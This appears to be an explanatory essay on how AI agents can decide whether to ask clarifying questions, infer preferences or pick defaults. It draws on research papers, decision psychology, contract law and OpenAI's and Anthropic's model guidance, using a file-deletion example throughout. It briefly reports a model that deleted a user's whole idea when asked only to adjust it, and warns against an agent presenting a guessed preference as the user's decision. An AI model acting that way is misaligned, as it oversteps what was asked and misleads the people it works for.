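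A vague problem report may lack many details, and its author will answer only so many questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which details are most worth asking for. From experts' notes on 112 badly specified reports, they identified six kinds of missing information: what went wrong, what should happen instead, how to implement the fix, how to reproduce the problem, which software versions are involved, and what any outside references contain. They then removed different combinations of these from well-specified reports and ran one coding agent on 700 of the edited reports. The agent solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

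To find out which omissions mattered most, the researchers trained a model to predict success from the kinds of information present. They then calculated each kind's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the prediction when added to different combinations of the others. Information about the error accounted for 34% of the total influence, implementation details for 18%, software versions for 16%, steps to reproduce the problem for 14%, and expected behaviour for about 10%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

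The order may also be specific to fixing software. An error message shows a programmer where to look, and the correct behaviour is often obvious once they have found the fault. But an agent can't tell from an export folder that the auditors will want a record of its deletion.

The researchers also argue that the information people omit most often isn't the information that matters most. This is hard to assess because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its table lists error information as missing from 65% of the reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but these figures are swapped in the text. If the table is right, people most often leave out error information, which is what the agent most needs.

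Important information is worth asking for only if the person can supply it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 incomplete reports. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the full report but not in the incomplete one. This measure is rough, since the person who wrote a report may know things that aren't in it. Answerable questions tended to ask for evidence the person could share, an exact value, a small amount of material, or the result of something the person could do. For example, a user can say which version of Python is installed but probably not which version would be best.

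The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask answerable questions about the kinds of information that mattered most. On 250 incomplete reports, a coding agent solved 22.4% when no questions were asked. It solved 35.6% after GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% after CLARITI asked an average of 3.0. With full reports, it solved 41.6%. CLARITI therefore helped about as much as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

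One report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example that produced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 also asked whether the spaces were explicit characters or came from the typesetting system's automatic spacing, a question few users could answer.

When the researchers trained CLARITI without rewarding answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of the problems, little better than with no questions. They think unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context, but this explanation can't be complete, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's questions were also about 34% answerable, and they helped the agent solve 29.6%. Even with the full training, CLARITI mostly asked for things the user couldn't supply or had already supplied. Real users, unlike the simulated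 one, might stop replying.

### What to ask, assume and check

If the request doesn't say what to deliver, the agent should usually ask before doing much work, since the answer becomes less useful as the work proceeds. AM-Bench suggests that answers would help most in this case. The principal also nearly always knows what they want done. As with ambiguous wording, the agent should name the likely options: "Should I delete these folders, or list them for you to approve?" It should also ask this way when the goal is vague rather than missing, even though it could make a plausible guess.

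When success conditions are missing, the agent should first look for them in the project. Liu and colleagues found that the agent could often discover them there. If it still has to ask, it should ask about something the principal can observe or decide. A manager who has never read the retention policy may not know which fields a deletion log needs, but can probably say what the auditors asked for or who spoke to them.

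The agent can fill in routine details from convention. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, but 22.9% for those that apply only in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. Newer models probably guess better, but format will probably remain easier to guess because its conventions are similar everywhere, while exceptions depend on the case. The agent can therefore choose a sensible name and date format for the deletion log, but it shouldn't assume that ordinary deletion rules cover files involved in a lawsuit.

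Principals can't solve the problem by listing every requirement, either. Yang and colleagues found that the models' accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as prompts listed more requirements.

An agent that asks only when it notices a gap in its instructions will seldom ask about an unstated constraint, because the instructions look complete without it. It should therefore check for constraints before any consequential action, such as deleting shared files or sending a message outside the company. Before deleting the exports, for example, it can find out who owns each folder, who else uses it, and which policies apply.

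If the records don't settle the matter, the agent should ask a specific question. "Has the legal department asked anyone to keep these files?" is better than "Are there any constraints?", because the manager may not connect a lawsuit with tidying a shared drive. If nobody can answer, the agent should choose a step that would do little harm if a limit does exist.

Under the basic rule for weighing questions, asking about a limit can be worthwhile even when the limit is unlikely to exist. If there is a 2% chance that a legal hold covers one of the folders, and asking takes 2 minutes, the agent should ask when the mistake would waste more than 100 minutes. Destroying evidence in a lawsuit would easily waste that much time, but deleting a cache that the computer rebuilds overnight would not, so the agent can clear the cache without asking.

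Huang and colleagues recommend that a principal with little time to write state the limits first, then the required result, then the inputs, partly because agents rarely ask about limits. They haven't tested whether this order helps. For the exports, the most useful addition to the manager's instruction might be "but keep anything Legal has on hold."

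## Preferences not stated, or not yet formed

Suppose the manager does add that sentence, and Legal has nothing on hold. The company's policy allows but doesn't require deleting exports after 24 months. The agent could delete all eight folders from 2021 to 2024, or keep the two from 2024 as a margin of safety. Either result would pass the audit, so the only thing the agent doesn't know is which one the manager prefers.

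The manager may prefer one result but not have said so, in which case asking reveals the preference. If the manager is indifferent, no answer can improve the result and the question wastes their time. If the manager has never thought about it, they will probably still pick something when asked, but their choice may depend on how the agent asks.

A question can take more time than it saves if the manager may not care about the result, even when the agent has no idea what the manager wants. Suppose a wrong guess would waste 10 minutes for a manager who has a preference, and the agent guesses right half the time. Asking would save an average of 5 minutes if the manager has a preference and nothing if they don't. If only three in ten managers would have one, asking would save 1.5 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes the question takes.

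An agent can't tell from a reply of "I don't mind" whether its manager is indifferent or couldn't picture the results. An indifferent manager will accept either result, while one who couldn't picture them may object on seeing one. The agent can go ahead, but it shouldn't record a preference. Similarly, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs a model, in one of its test prompts, to leave a topic out of the user's profile if the user has no strong preference about it.

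### Constructed preferences

Psychologists call a preference *constructed* if the person forms it while answering. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed experiments that asked people for the same preference in different ways. The answers often changed with the method, which wouldn't happen if people were simply reporting a preference they already had.

In one experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. One had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the bet with the 79-chip prize, including 87% of those who had chosen the other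 bet.

Slovic explains that naming a price for a bet draws attention to amounts of money, while choosing between bets gives more weight to the chance of winning. Choosing also favours the option that is easiest to justify. When people chose between two road-safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

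After much effort, economists eliminated these reversals in experimental markets where people repeatedly made the same kind of decision, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A manager deciding once about two folders has none of these aids. Still, Slovic's account is about complex or unfamiliar decisions, and many preferences are stable. Someone who always books an aisle seat, for example, doesn't construct that preference each time.

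If the manager has no settled view, asking "Do you want to be safe or save space?" probably favours keeping the folders, because safety is easier to defend. Asking "How much would you pay each month to store these?" draws attention to the cost and may favour deleting them. The agent can act on either answer, but it shouldn't assume it will last. Simon (2008) found that preferences that changed while people were making a decision reverted within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. An agent that stores "prefers a margin of safety" after one such answer may apply it for years.

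### Inferring a preference without asking

An agent can sometimes work out a preference from the manager's past choices. If the manager kept the most recent deletable folders in the last two clean-ups, they will probably want to keep the most recent ones again. This evidence is weaker if circumstances have changed, for example if the drive was half empty then and is nearly full now.

Stored memory lets an agent use such evidence across conversations, but memories go out of date. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests models on long histories in which users' preferences change, and measures how often a model picks the earlier preference. The agent should therefore store the date and circumstances with each preference. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for agents that work with people, treats what to carry forward from past interactions and what to leave behind as a separate design question.

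If the agent knows nothing about this manager, it can consider what similar people chose. Examples of other users' preferences improved REVOIR's results on household tasks. This approach helps less when people differ more. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) asked people which articles they would read, which email addresses a program should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The average entropy of the answers was 0.77 bits, about the same as for a yes-or-no question on which three-quarters of people agree. An agent that followed the majority on such a question would be wrong for one person in four.

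### What people leave intact

People also reveal preferences by how they leave their surroundings. In the main example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still unbroken, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it.

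Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 30% chance of breaking it on each crossing, so it would have had about a 3% chance of surviving all ten. If she did care, the chance of breaking it would have been 1% each time, and the vase would have had about a 90% chance of surviving. An intact vase is therefore 32 times as likely if she cares. A robot that initially thought both equally likely should now be 97% sure that she does. The carpet provides no such evidence, because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

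Shah and colleagues turn this into a general method. They write θ for a list of weights, one for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. They write *s*₀ for the room as the robot finds it, and compute

P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(*history* | θ)

where the sum covers every sequence of movements by Alice that would have ended in *s*₀. They assume that Alice usually picks the better action but sometimes doesn't. The method looks for the weights that make the observed room most likely, starting from a mild assumption that weights are small. The robot then acts on these inferred weights plus a multiple of the stated task.

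In small simulated worlds, the researchers compared the method with robots that avoided changing things. In one world, a toy train stops running unless someone gives it a new battery, but the robot's assigned task involves only the door. One battery is already missing and the train is running, so the robot infers that Alice wants the train kept running and puts in the remaining battery. The robots that avoid change leave the battery alone, and the train stops.

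The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact, and broke it. The robot did better when it wasn't told where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that passed the vase.

The same problem arises with the exports. The survival of the 2024 folders suggests that somebody wanted them if someone tidies the drive every month, but not if nobody ever does, since every folder would then have survived anyway. A folder that a colleague has renamed "2024_KEEP" is better evidence, because renaming it took some effort. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), a follow-up that works backwards from the observed state, relies on the same idea that people care about what they have put effort into. It also concludes that such evidence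 can't fully replace being told what people want.

An agent can more safely use such inferences to decide what to leave alone than to decide what to do. In another simulated world, a robot with no task sees two apples in a basket and starts harvesting more. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set. Their method also tends to favour keeping things as they are, whereas a request usually calls for a change. They suggest that a robot could tell Alice about such a conflict and ask her. Likewise, the agent should mention the renamed folder before deleting it.

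### Comparisons and open questions

If the agent does ask, a comparison between options is informative only when each has an advantage. Suppose the eight folders take up 60 gigabytes, and the two from 2024 account for 20 of those gigabytes. The agent could ask whether the manager would rather free all 60 gigabytes or keep those two folders and free only 40. The answer shows whether the manager values the two folders more than 20 gigabytes of space.

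An agent that needed a more general rule could ask about other amounts. If the folders might be worth anything up to 80 gigabytes, it could first ask about 40, then about 20 or 60, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so three answers narrow it to 10 gigabytes. For this deletion, only the comparison at 20 matters. The method assumes that the manager has a stable figure in mind, which Slovic's experiments give reason to doubt.

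Open questions let people mention things the agent hasn't thought of. Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared three ways for GPT-4 to learn what someone wanted: asking open questions, asking yes-or-no questions, and inventing cases for the person to judge, such as a particular email address. They assigned 388 people to these methods or to alternatives such as describing their preferences in writing, gave each person up to five minutes, then tested how well GPT-4 predicted that person's decisions.

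GPT-4's questions and invented cases beat written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the speed of learning also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in every domain, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. People generally didn't find answering GPT-4 more demanding than writing a description. They also didn't always know their own rules. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

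*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) found that comparisons worked better when a statistical model chose them, based on the remaining uncertainty about the person's preferences, than when a language model chose them on its own. When a language model made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons. Using the statistical model for predictions helped even more, but it couldn't process open answers.

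### Preferences that form along the way

Neither kind of question helps much if people can't say what they want until they see it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay and finds the first draft wrong without knowing why. When asked what tone they want, they can only suggest "something different". One draft then seems too emotional and the next too distant. They realise only after several more attempts that they want an essay that is revealing but restrained.

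To train models to help with this, Kim and colleagues simulated users whose preferences are arranged in a tree. A user might start out knowing only that a poem should include an animal, with "a pet" below that in the tree and "a cat" below "a pet". The user can state only the preferences it has discovered. It discovers another when the model produces something that fits that preference or asks about it specifically, and near misses can also together lead to a discovery. The model earns a point for each discovery and loses up to one point for a long reply.

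The researchers built the trees from existing stories, articles and drawings, and each conversation lasted five turns. They scored models on the share of preferences users discovered, excluding preferences that users discovered with every model or with none. In creative writing, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 35.2% without special instructions, 39.0% when prompted to help users discover what they wanted, and 45.2% after training. The trained version also wrote about a third less text than the prompted one. Training didn't always help. On technical writing, the best trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0%, compared with 49.1% for the original.

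Some of the competing models did badly because they asked general questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This result was partly built into the simulator, so the study with real people is a better test. In that study, 75 people each used the trained model, the original or the prompted version. With the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the prompted version. If the groups were equal in size, only one more person gave a rating that high to the trained model than to the original. Participants liked the trained model's suggestions, but some found the options overwhelming, and one complained that the model had deleted an entire idea when asked only to adjust it.

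As Liu and colleagues point out, the simulated users could discover only preferences that were already in their trees. A model can't persuade such a user to want something new, so these simulations can't show how far its suggestions shape what real people end up wanting. The human conversations provide a little reassurance, since only 4 of the 75 included a genuine reversal of preference. But that count would miss anyone who adopted a model's suggestion early and kept it.

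Other people need an explanation more than a draft. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, distinguish product features that people can judge when asked, such as price, from those they must see and those they must first learn about, such as the difference between two fabrics. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Each person could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and nobody could state all ten preferences without help. After seeing examples, people stated a preference in 85% of cases, and after an explanation in 75%. Help let people answer, but the study doesn't show that they would give the same answer a week later. Different people could also need different help with the same feature, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what to ask and what to show.

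Saracay and colleagues then simulated shoppers who needed such help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had five turns to help the shopper work out those preferences, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% under this second condition in any of the three product categories. Sometimes the right item was on the list, but the shopper hadn't learned enough to recognise it.

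Models may also stop too early. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests that became more specific as the conversation went on. One simulated shopper wanted a toy excavator but began by asking for "something to keep him busy". When the models decided they were ready to start, they picked the intended task out of 15 candidates only 22–32% of the time on average, depending on the kind of task. People in the same position picked the right one 48% of the time. GPT-5.4 typically committed to a task within about two turns, whether it was shopping, coding or office work. The researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or as low as it would go, so these results may understate what the models can do.

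A question can also make people change their minds. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, simulated users who had limited patience for questions and might quietly revise their goal when an agent asked about a related topic. Asking still helped. In a retail setting, the best method completed 71.6% of tasks, compared with 49.9% for an agent that never asked. Changes of goal lowered success, though less for agents that were better at clarifying. The simulation can't show whether asking more makes people change their minds more, because Zhang and colleagues limited the number of possible changes, and questions could use these up but not add new ones. An agent that has asked about one folder should check that the manager's earlier answers still hold, especially if the reply sounds hesitant.

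### Values and sensitive matters

The case for asking is strongest when the decision is personal. An agent that quietly infers someone's values gives them no chance to object, and one that relies on what most people want will serve people with unusual preferences badly. Medicine has moved toward asking, with doctors giving patients the main responsibility for difficult choices. But according to Slovic, the philosopher Douglas MacLean thought that constructed preferences complicate this. If a patient forms a preference while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to create it. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes a longer conversation than asking for consent.

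But questions about values are tiring to answer and can be intrusive. Li, Tamkin and colleagues warn that a few facts about someone can be enough to predict many others, so even a harmless answer may reveal more than the person intended. Guessing instead of asking doesn't protect privacy either. An agent that reads someone's medical emails to decide which hotel room they need intrudes more than one that asks, "Do you need step-free access?" The person can answer that question without explaining why, so the agent learns only what the booking requires. It doesn't need to keep the answer after the trip unless the person wants it to.

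Leading questions are harder to avoid. Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for signs that talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences and found none. However, they compared the share of people in each group who said yes to each question. Those shares could have stayed the same if the conversation had pushed some people towards yes and others towards no. Participants also spent only a few minutes with the model, which had no stake in their answers.

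Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Everyone received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each failed one requirement, for example by missing a deadline.

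People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in the part of the decision they had been asked about. Their recommendations were also tailored to their answers, so the tailoring may have contributed to the effect along with the questions. Either way, Zheng and colleagues give agents good reason not to treat quick approval after a question as proof that a plan is right. An agent should check the plan against the stated requirements itself.

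On balance, an agent should ask about a personal matter when the answer would change what it does and the person would reasonably expect to make the decision. It can reduce its influence on the answer by describing a benefit and a drawback of each option, as Zheng and colleagues did, and by accepting "no preference" as an answer. If the person seems unsure, the agent shouldn't press them to choose, and a default they can change later is often better.

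### When to show instead of ask

Samples are most useful when people can recognise what they want but can't describe it, as with the tone of an essay or the layout of a report. They also need to be quick to produce and easy to discard. Asking a question is better when the person already knows the answer, since reading two drafts to convey "use British spelling" wastes time. Asking is also better when making a sample would do harm, as sending a trial email to a customer might.

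REVOIR, the system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, counts the correction an action is likely to prompt as part of that action's value. A rough draft that the agent expects the user to reject can likewise be worth producing if the rejection will show what to change.

Drafts can lead people just as questions can. Kim and colleagues note that people struggle to move away from a polished result. Two or three short, rough samples are therefore better than a single finished one. The samples should differ in one important respect, and by enough to give people something to react to. Once someone has a clear favourite, the agent should stop offering alternatives and refine the favourite.

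An agent can show the effects of an action in the same way without carrying it out. For the exports, it could list two plans side by side, one deleting all eight folders to free 60 gigabytes and the other keeping the two from 2024 and freeing 40. A manager who had no view about "a margin of safety" may notice that one of those folders holds data from a disputed contract, and know what to keep.

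## Choosing a default and saying so

Showing the manager two plans side by side helps only if the manager looks at them. If the manager is in meetings all day, or the choice isn't worth an interruption, the agent has to pick a plan itself. A reasonable default is acceptable to most principals in the same position, easy to reverse, and presented so the principal can see that the agent chose it.

People may accept a default they don't prefer. Suppose seven in ten operations managers would rather delete all eight folders from 2021 to 2024, and the other three would keep the two from 2024. Most of the seven would tolerate two leftover folders, but the other three might not accept losing theirs.

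### The popular choice and the cheaper mistake

Someone has to spend 3 minutes deleting the two 2024 folders if the agent wrongly keeps them, but 40 minutes rebuilding them from the database if it wrongly deletes them. There is a 30% chance that the manager wants them, so deleting all eight folders wastes 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes on average, while keeping these two wastes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 minutes. The agent should keep them, even though most managers would want them deleted.

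The popular choice is the better default here only if more than 93% of managers would want it. At 95%, deleting everything loses 2 minutes on average, while keeping two folders loses 2.85. So the agent has to consider how likely each mistake is as well as how much time it would lose.

If the drive keeps deleted files for a month, restoring the two folders takes only 3 minutes. Both mistakes then waste the same amount of time, so the agent should do what most managers want. But this assumes that the manager learns of the deletion within the month, which is one reason the agent has to tell the manager which default it chose.

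Sometimes no default is good enough. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether to tell customers that the company has deleted their records. Some managers would be angry if it emailed customers without permission, and others if it stayed silent. It can't take back an email, so it should ask.

### Defaults in contract law

Courts also choose defaults when two parties disagree about something their contract doesn't cover. Traditionally, they fill the gap with whatever most parties would have wanted. In "Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts" (1989), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that this is sometimes a mistake. They thought lawmakers should also consider how easily people can replace a default that doesn't suit them, and how much they lose if they don't. If the majority can easily write their own term, the better default may be the one that suits the minority.

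Ayres and Gertner also described *penalty defaults*, which at least one party would dislike and so has a reason to replace. One of their examples is the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier couldn't have foreseen them. Under this rule, a mill owner who would lose an unusual amount from a delay has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand. The carrier can then take more care or charge more.

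American sales law provides another example. If a contract omits the price, a court will supply a reasonable one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. Ayres and Gertner argue that this is because the parties can state a quantity much more easily than a court can work it out later.

People who design agents can use penalty defaults. If a purchasing agent can't spend anything until someone sets a budget, a manager who wants it to buy something will set one. This works only if the manager knows about the rule, or at least discovers it before the purchase is urgent.

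An agent shouldn't invent penalty defaults during a task, though. Ayres and Gertner were partly concerned with people who leave gaps in a contract on purpose, because revealing what they know would weaken their bargaining position. The operations manager isn't bargaining with the agent and probably just didn't think about the 2024 folders. Doing something unwelcome to encourage fuller instructions next time would waste more of the manager's time than asking a question.

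### When a question is an imposition

Asking isn't always the more respectful option. In "Choosing Not to Choose" (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that people often want to leave a decision to someone else, perhaps because they are busy, know little about the subject, or don't want the responsibility. Sunstein considers making them choose anyway a form of paternalism, because it overrides their preference not to. People who support requiring a choice usually see it as the alternative to paternalism.

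Sunstein thinks requiring a choice makes most sense when people's needs vary a lot, they understand the options, or they have reason to distrust whoever would set the default. Defaults make more sense when the subject is technical and unfamiliar and one option suits nearly everyone. He also describes a compromise, which is to ask people whether they want to choose, and to give a default to those who don't.

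An agent can offer this compromise in one sentence: "I'm keeping the two 2024 folders unless you'd rather I deleted them." The manager can decide or ignore the matter. If the agent instead asks a question and stops all work until the manager replies, the manager can't ignore it, however polite it is.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 tells models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question (OpenAI, 2025). They should first look for the missing information in the context, in files or on the web. They should then usually attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless a mistake would be too harmful or the task is too unclear.

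OpenAI illustrated this with worked examples:

| Request | What OpenAI wanted the model to do |
|---|---|
| Name popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester |
| Give the roster of "the giants" | Ask which team or cover them all, unless stored memory shows which team the user supports |
| Help write a Valentine's card to a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
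| Translate Python code into JavaScript and output only the code | Assume a runtime environment (the software that will run the code) and name it in a comment |
| Plan and book a business trip to London | List the planned bookings, assumptions and a spending limit, then ask for approval |
| Unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails | Offer to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them |

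A wrong guess wastes only a few seconds in both the Rochester and Giants examples. They probably differ in how likely the guess is to be right. In a question about colleges, "Rochester" is more likely to mean the one in New York, but "the giants" could easily be a baseball team or an American football team.

The Valentine's card is harder to reconcile with the general advice to attempt the task. OpenAI fairly objected to a generic card full of stock phrases, but a short draft followed by a question might help someone who can't describe the tone they want until they see an example.

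OpenAI told a model with nothing else to go on to assume that users have preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". That works for choosing a date format but less well for deciding how many old exports to keep, because the average person has never prepared for an audit. The preferences of other operations managers are a better guide, and this manager's past choices are better still.

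OpenAI also forbade its models from pursuing revenue for the company. This partly addresses Sunstein's concern about distrust, since a default can easily favour whoever set it. But developers who build products on OpenAI's models can give them their own instructions, and a travel company might want its agent to suggest the hotels that pay it commission.

For longer tasks, the 2025 version required a *scope of autonomy*, an understanding between user and model about what the model may do, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. The model could announce steps that the request logically required and carry on, but it needed confirmation for anything the request didn't clearly imply. It had to stay within the scope even if going further would help the user. OpenAI wanted a narrow scope, but not so narrow that users had to confirm trivial actions, because they might get used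 to approving everything.

The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that a new subsection covers how models should use past conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. Models that do this well should need to ask about the Giants less often.

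The new version also warns against reading too much into context. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about the danger of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage tells the model not to treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one the user has already made. This is a good rule for defaults. The agent may keep the 2024 folders because it expects the manager to want them, but its report shouldn't imply that the manager asked it to keep them.

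Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The examples also describe what OpenAI is aiming for. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. Claude should consider what the person is asking for now, what they ultimately want to achieve, and the unstated standards a result should meet. For example, someone who asks for help with a program probably wants Claude to keep using the same programming language. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what people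 really want, and it tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the main decision about whether to ask or assume to the model's judgment. OpenAI lists what to weigh and gives examples, but the model has to estimate the downsides. Anthropic explains its reasons and leaves Claude to decide when an ambiguity is genuine. The companies therefore differ less on this question than Mowshowitz's contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue suggests.

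Neither company sets a confidence level below which a model must ask. This is sensible, because the right level depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Examples make a model's behaviour easier to predict and criticise. A user who gets the San Francisco Giants' roster without any explanation can point to OpenAI's example and say the model got it wrong. It would be harder to show that Claude had misjudged whether an ambiguity was genuine. But a model that learns from examples may copy their surface features. For example, the requests about the exports and the promotional emails both involve deleting old things, but archiving the exports could break the rules if the company isn't allowed to keep the data.

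### When nobody can reply

OpenAI distinguished between conversations and *programmatic* settings, in which other software uses the model's output. In the 2025 version, it encouraged models in programmatic settings to complete requests without asking clarifying questions, even if the requests were somewhat ambiguous. A question would be useless there and might crash a program built to receive code. Models were to assume they were in a conversation unless the instructions suggested otherwise.

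That advice suits a model that only produces text, but an agent running overnight can also delete files. OpenAI separately required agents to minimise irreversible harm when the user's goals were unclear. They were to prefer steps they could reverse themselves over steps the user would have to reverse. Every scope of autonomy also needed a time limit, after which the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope.

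The advice on asking questions was a "guideline", which context alone could override, but the rule on side effects was at the "root" level, which nobody could override. An unattended agent could therefore skip a question without abandoning caution. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version moves the rule on side effects down to the "user" level, which still outranks a guideline but which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

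Anthropic's constitution treats waiting for a person mainly as lost time. During long autonomous tasks, Claude should look for ways to reduce that time, such as finding a way to ask someone a question or making its choices clear and reversible, while it continues with other work. It should be especially careful with destructive actions, because a pause is usually most worthwhile just before one. Anthropic also considers it acceptable for Claude to report that it can't find a way to do a task as specified.

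The two companies' instructions lead to much the same plan for the exports. Suppose it is Thursday evening and the manager has gone home. The agent can delete the six folders from 2021 to 2023, which the manager clearly wants gone, keep the two from 2024, and leave a message about them. It shouldn't treat the manager's silence as permission to delete the 2024 folders.

The JavaScript example suggests that a message can be useful even when nobody is there to answer it. Whoever maintains the code later will see which environment the model assumed, and that person is the most likely to need the information, though someone else may have made the request.

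### Assumptions that nobody reads

All this advice depends on the agent stating its assumptions, but people may not read them. A line such as "I assumed you no longer needed the 2024 exports" might then help the agent's developer more than the manager, because the developer could point to it if the manager later complained. Courts can also treat silence as agreement. The High Court of Australia, for example, allowed a jury to consider principals' failure to object.

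People ignore some disclosures. In "Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?" (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. People probably read an agent's disclosures more often, because licences are long and shoppers can't negotiate them, whereas a manager can read one sentence about the company's own files and act on it.

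Evidence from AI assistants isn't very reassuring, though. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the recommendations. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests may mean that most requests are fine, or that people have stopped checking them.

People may keep a default even when they are told about it. Loewenstein, Bryce, Hagmann and Rajpal (2015), in "Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged", asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form that sets out the care someone wants at the end of life. The form had a default answer, and telling people about the default and its likely influence did little to weaken its effect.

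The objection therefore has some merit, and it affects which default the agent should choose. Suppose again that the drive keeps deleted files for a month. If the manager wanted the 2024 folders and reads the agent's note in time, restoring them takes 3 minutes. If the manager doesn't read it, rebuilding them takes 40 minutes. With a 50% chance that the manager reads the note, deleting all eight folders loses 0.3 × 21.5 = 6.45 minutes on average. Keeping the two 2024 folders loses only 2.1 minutes on average, provided that the only harm from unwanted folders is the 3 minutes it takes to delete them. Deleting everything is the better default only if the manager has at least an 89% chance of reading the note within the month.

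An agent that doesn't know whether anyone will read its note should choose a default that would be acceptable even if nobody did. The note is still worth writing, because some managers will read it and correct a mistake, and a colleague who later looks for a missing folder can use it to find out what happened.

The agent can also make the note more likely to work by leaving out assumptions that would take longer to read than they would save on average. Suppose the manager takes 0.1 minutes (6 seconds) to read each one. If there is a 5% chance that the manager wants a different date format in the deletion log, and mentioning the format would save one minute in that case, the average saving is 0.05 minutes, so the agent should leave it out. If there is a 70% chance that the manager didn't want to keep the 2024 folders, and a note would save 5 minutes of working out why they are still there,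 the average saving is 3.5 minutes, so the agent should put that first.

In OpenAI's London example, the model proposes a $4,000 spending limit that the user never mentioned, but lists it fourth of six items, after the flights, hotel and transfers. A user who glances at the first few lines and approves the list may not realise they have also approved the budget. The model should put the limit first or ask about it separately, because the user hasn't seen that figure before and could lose the most if it is wrong.

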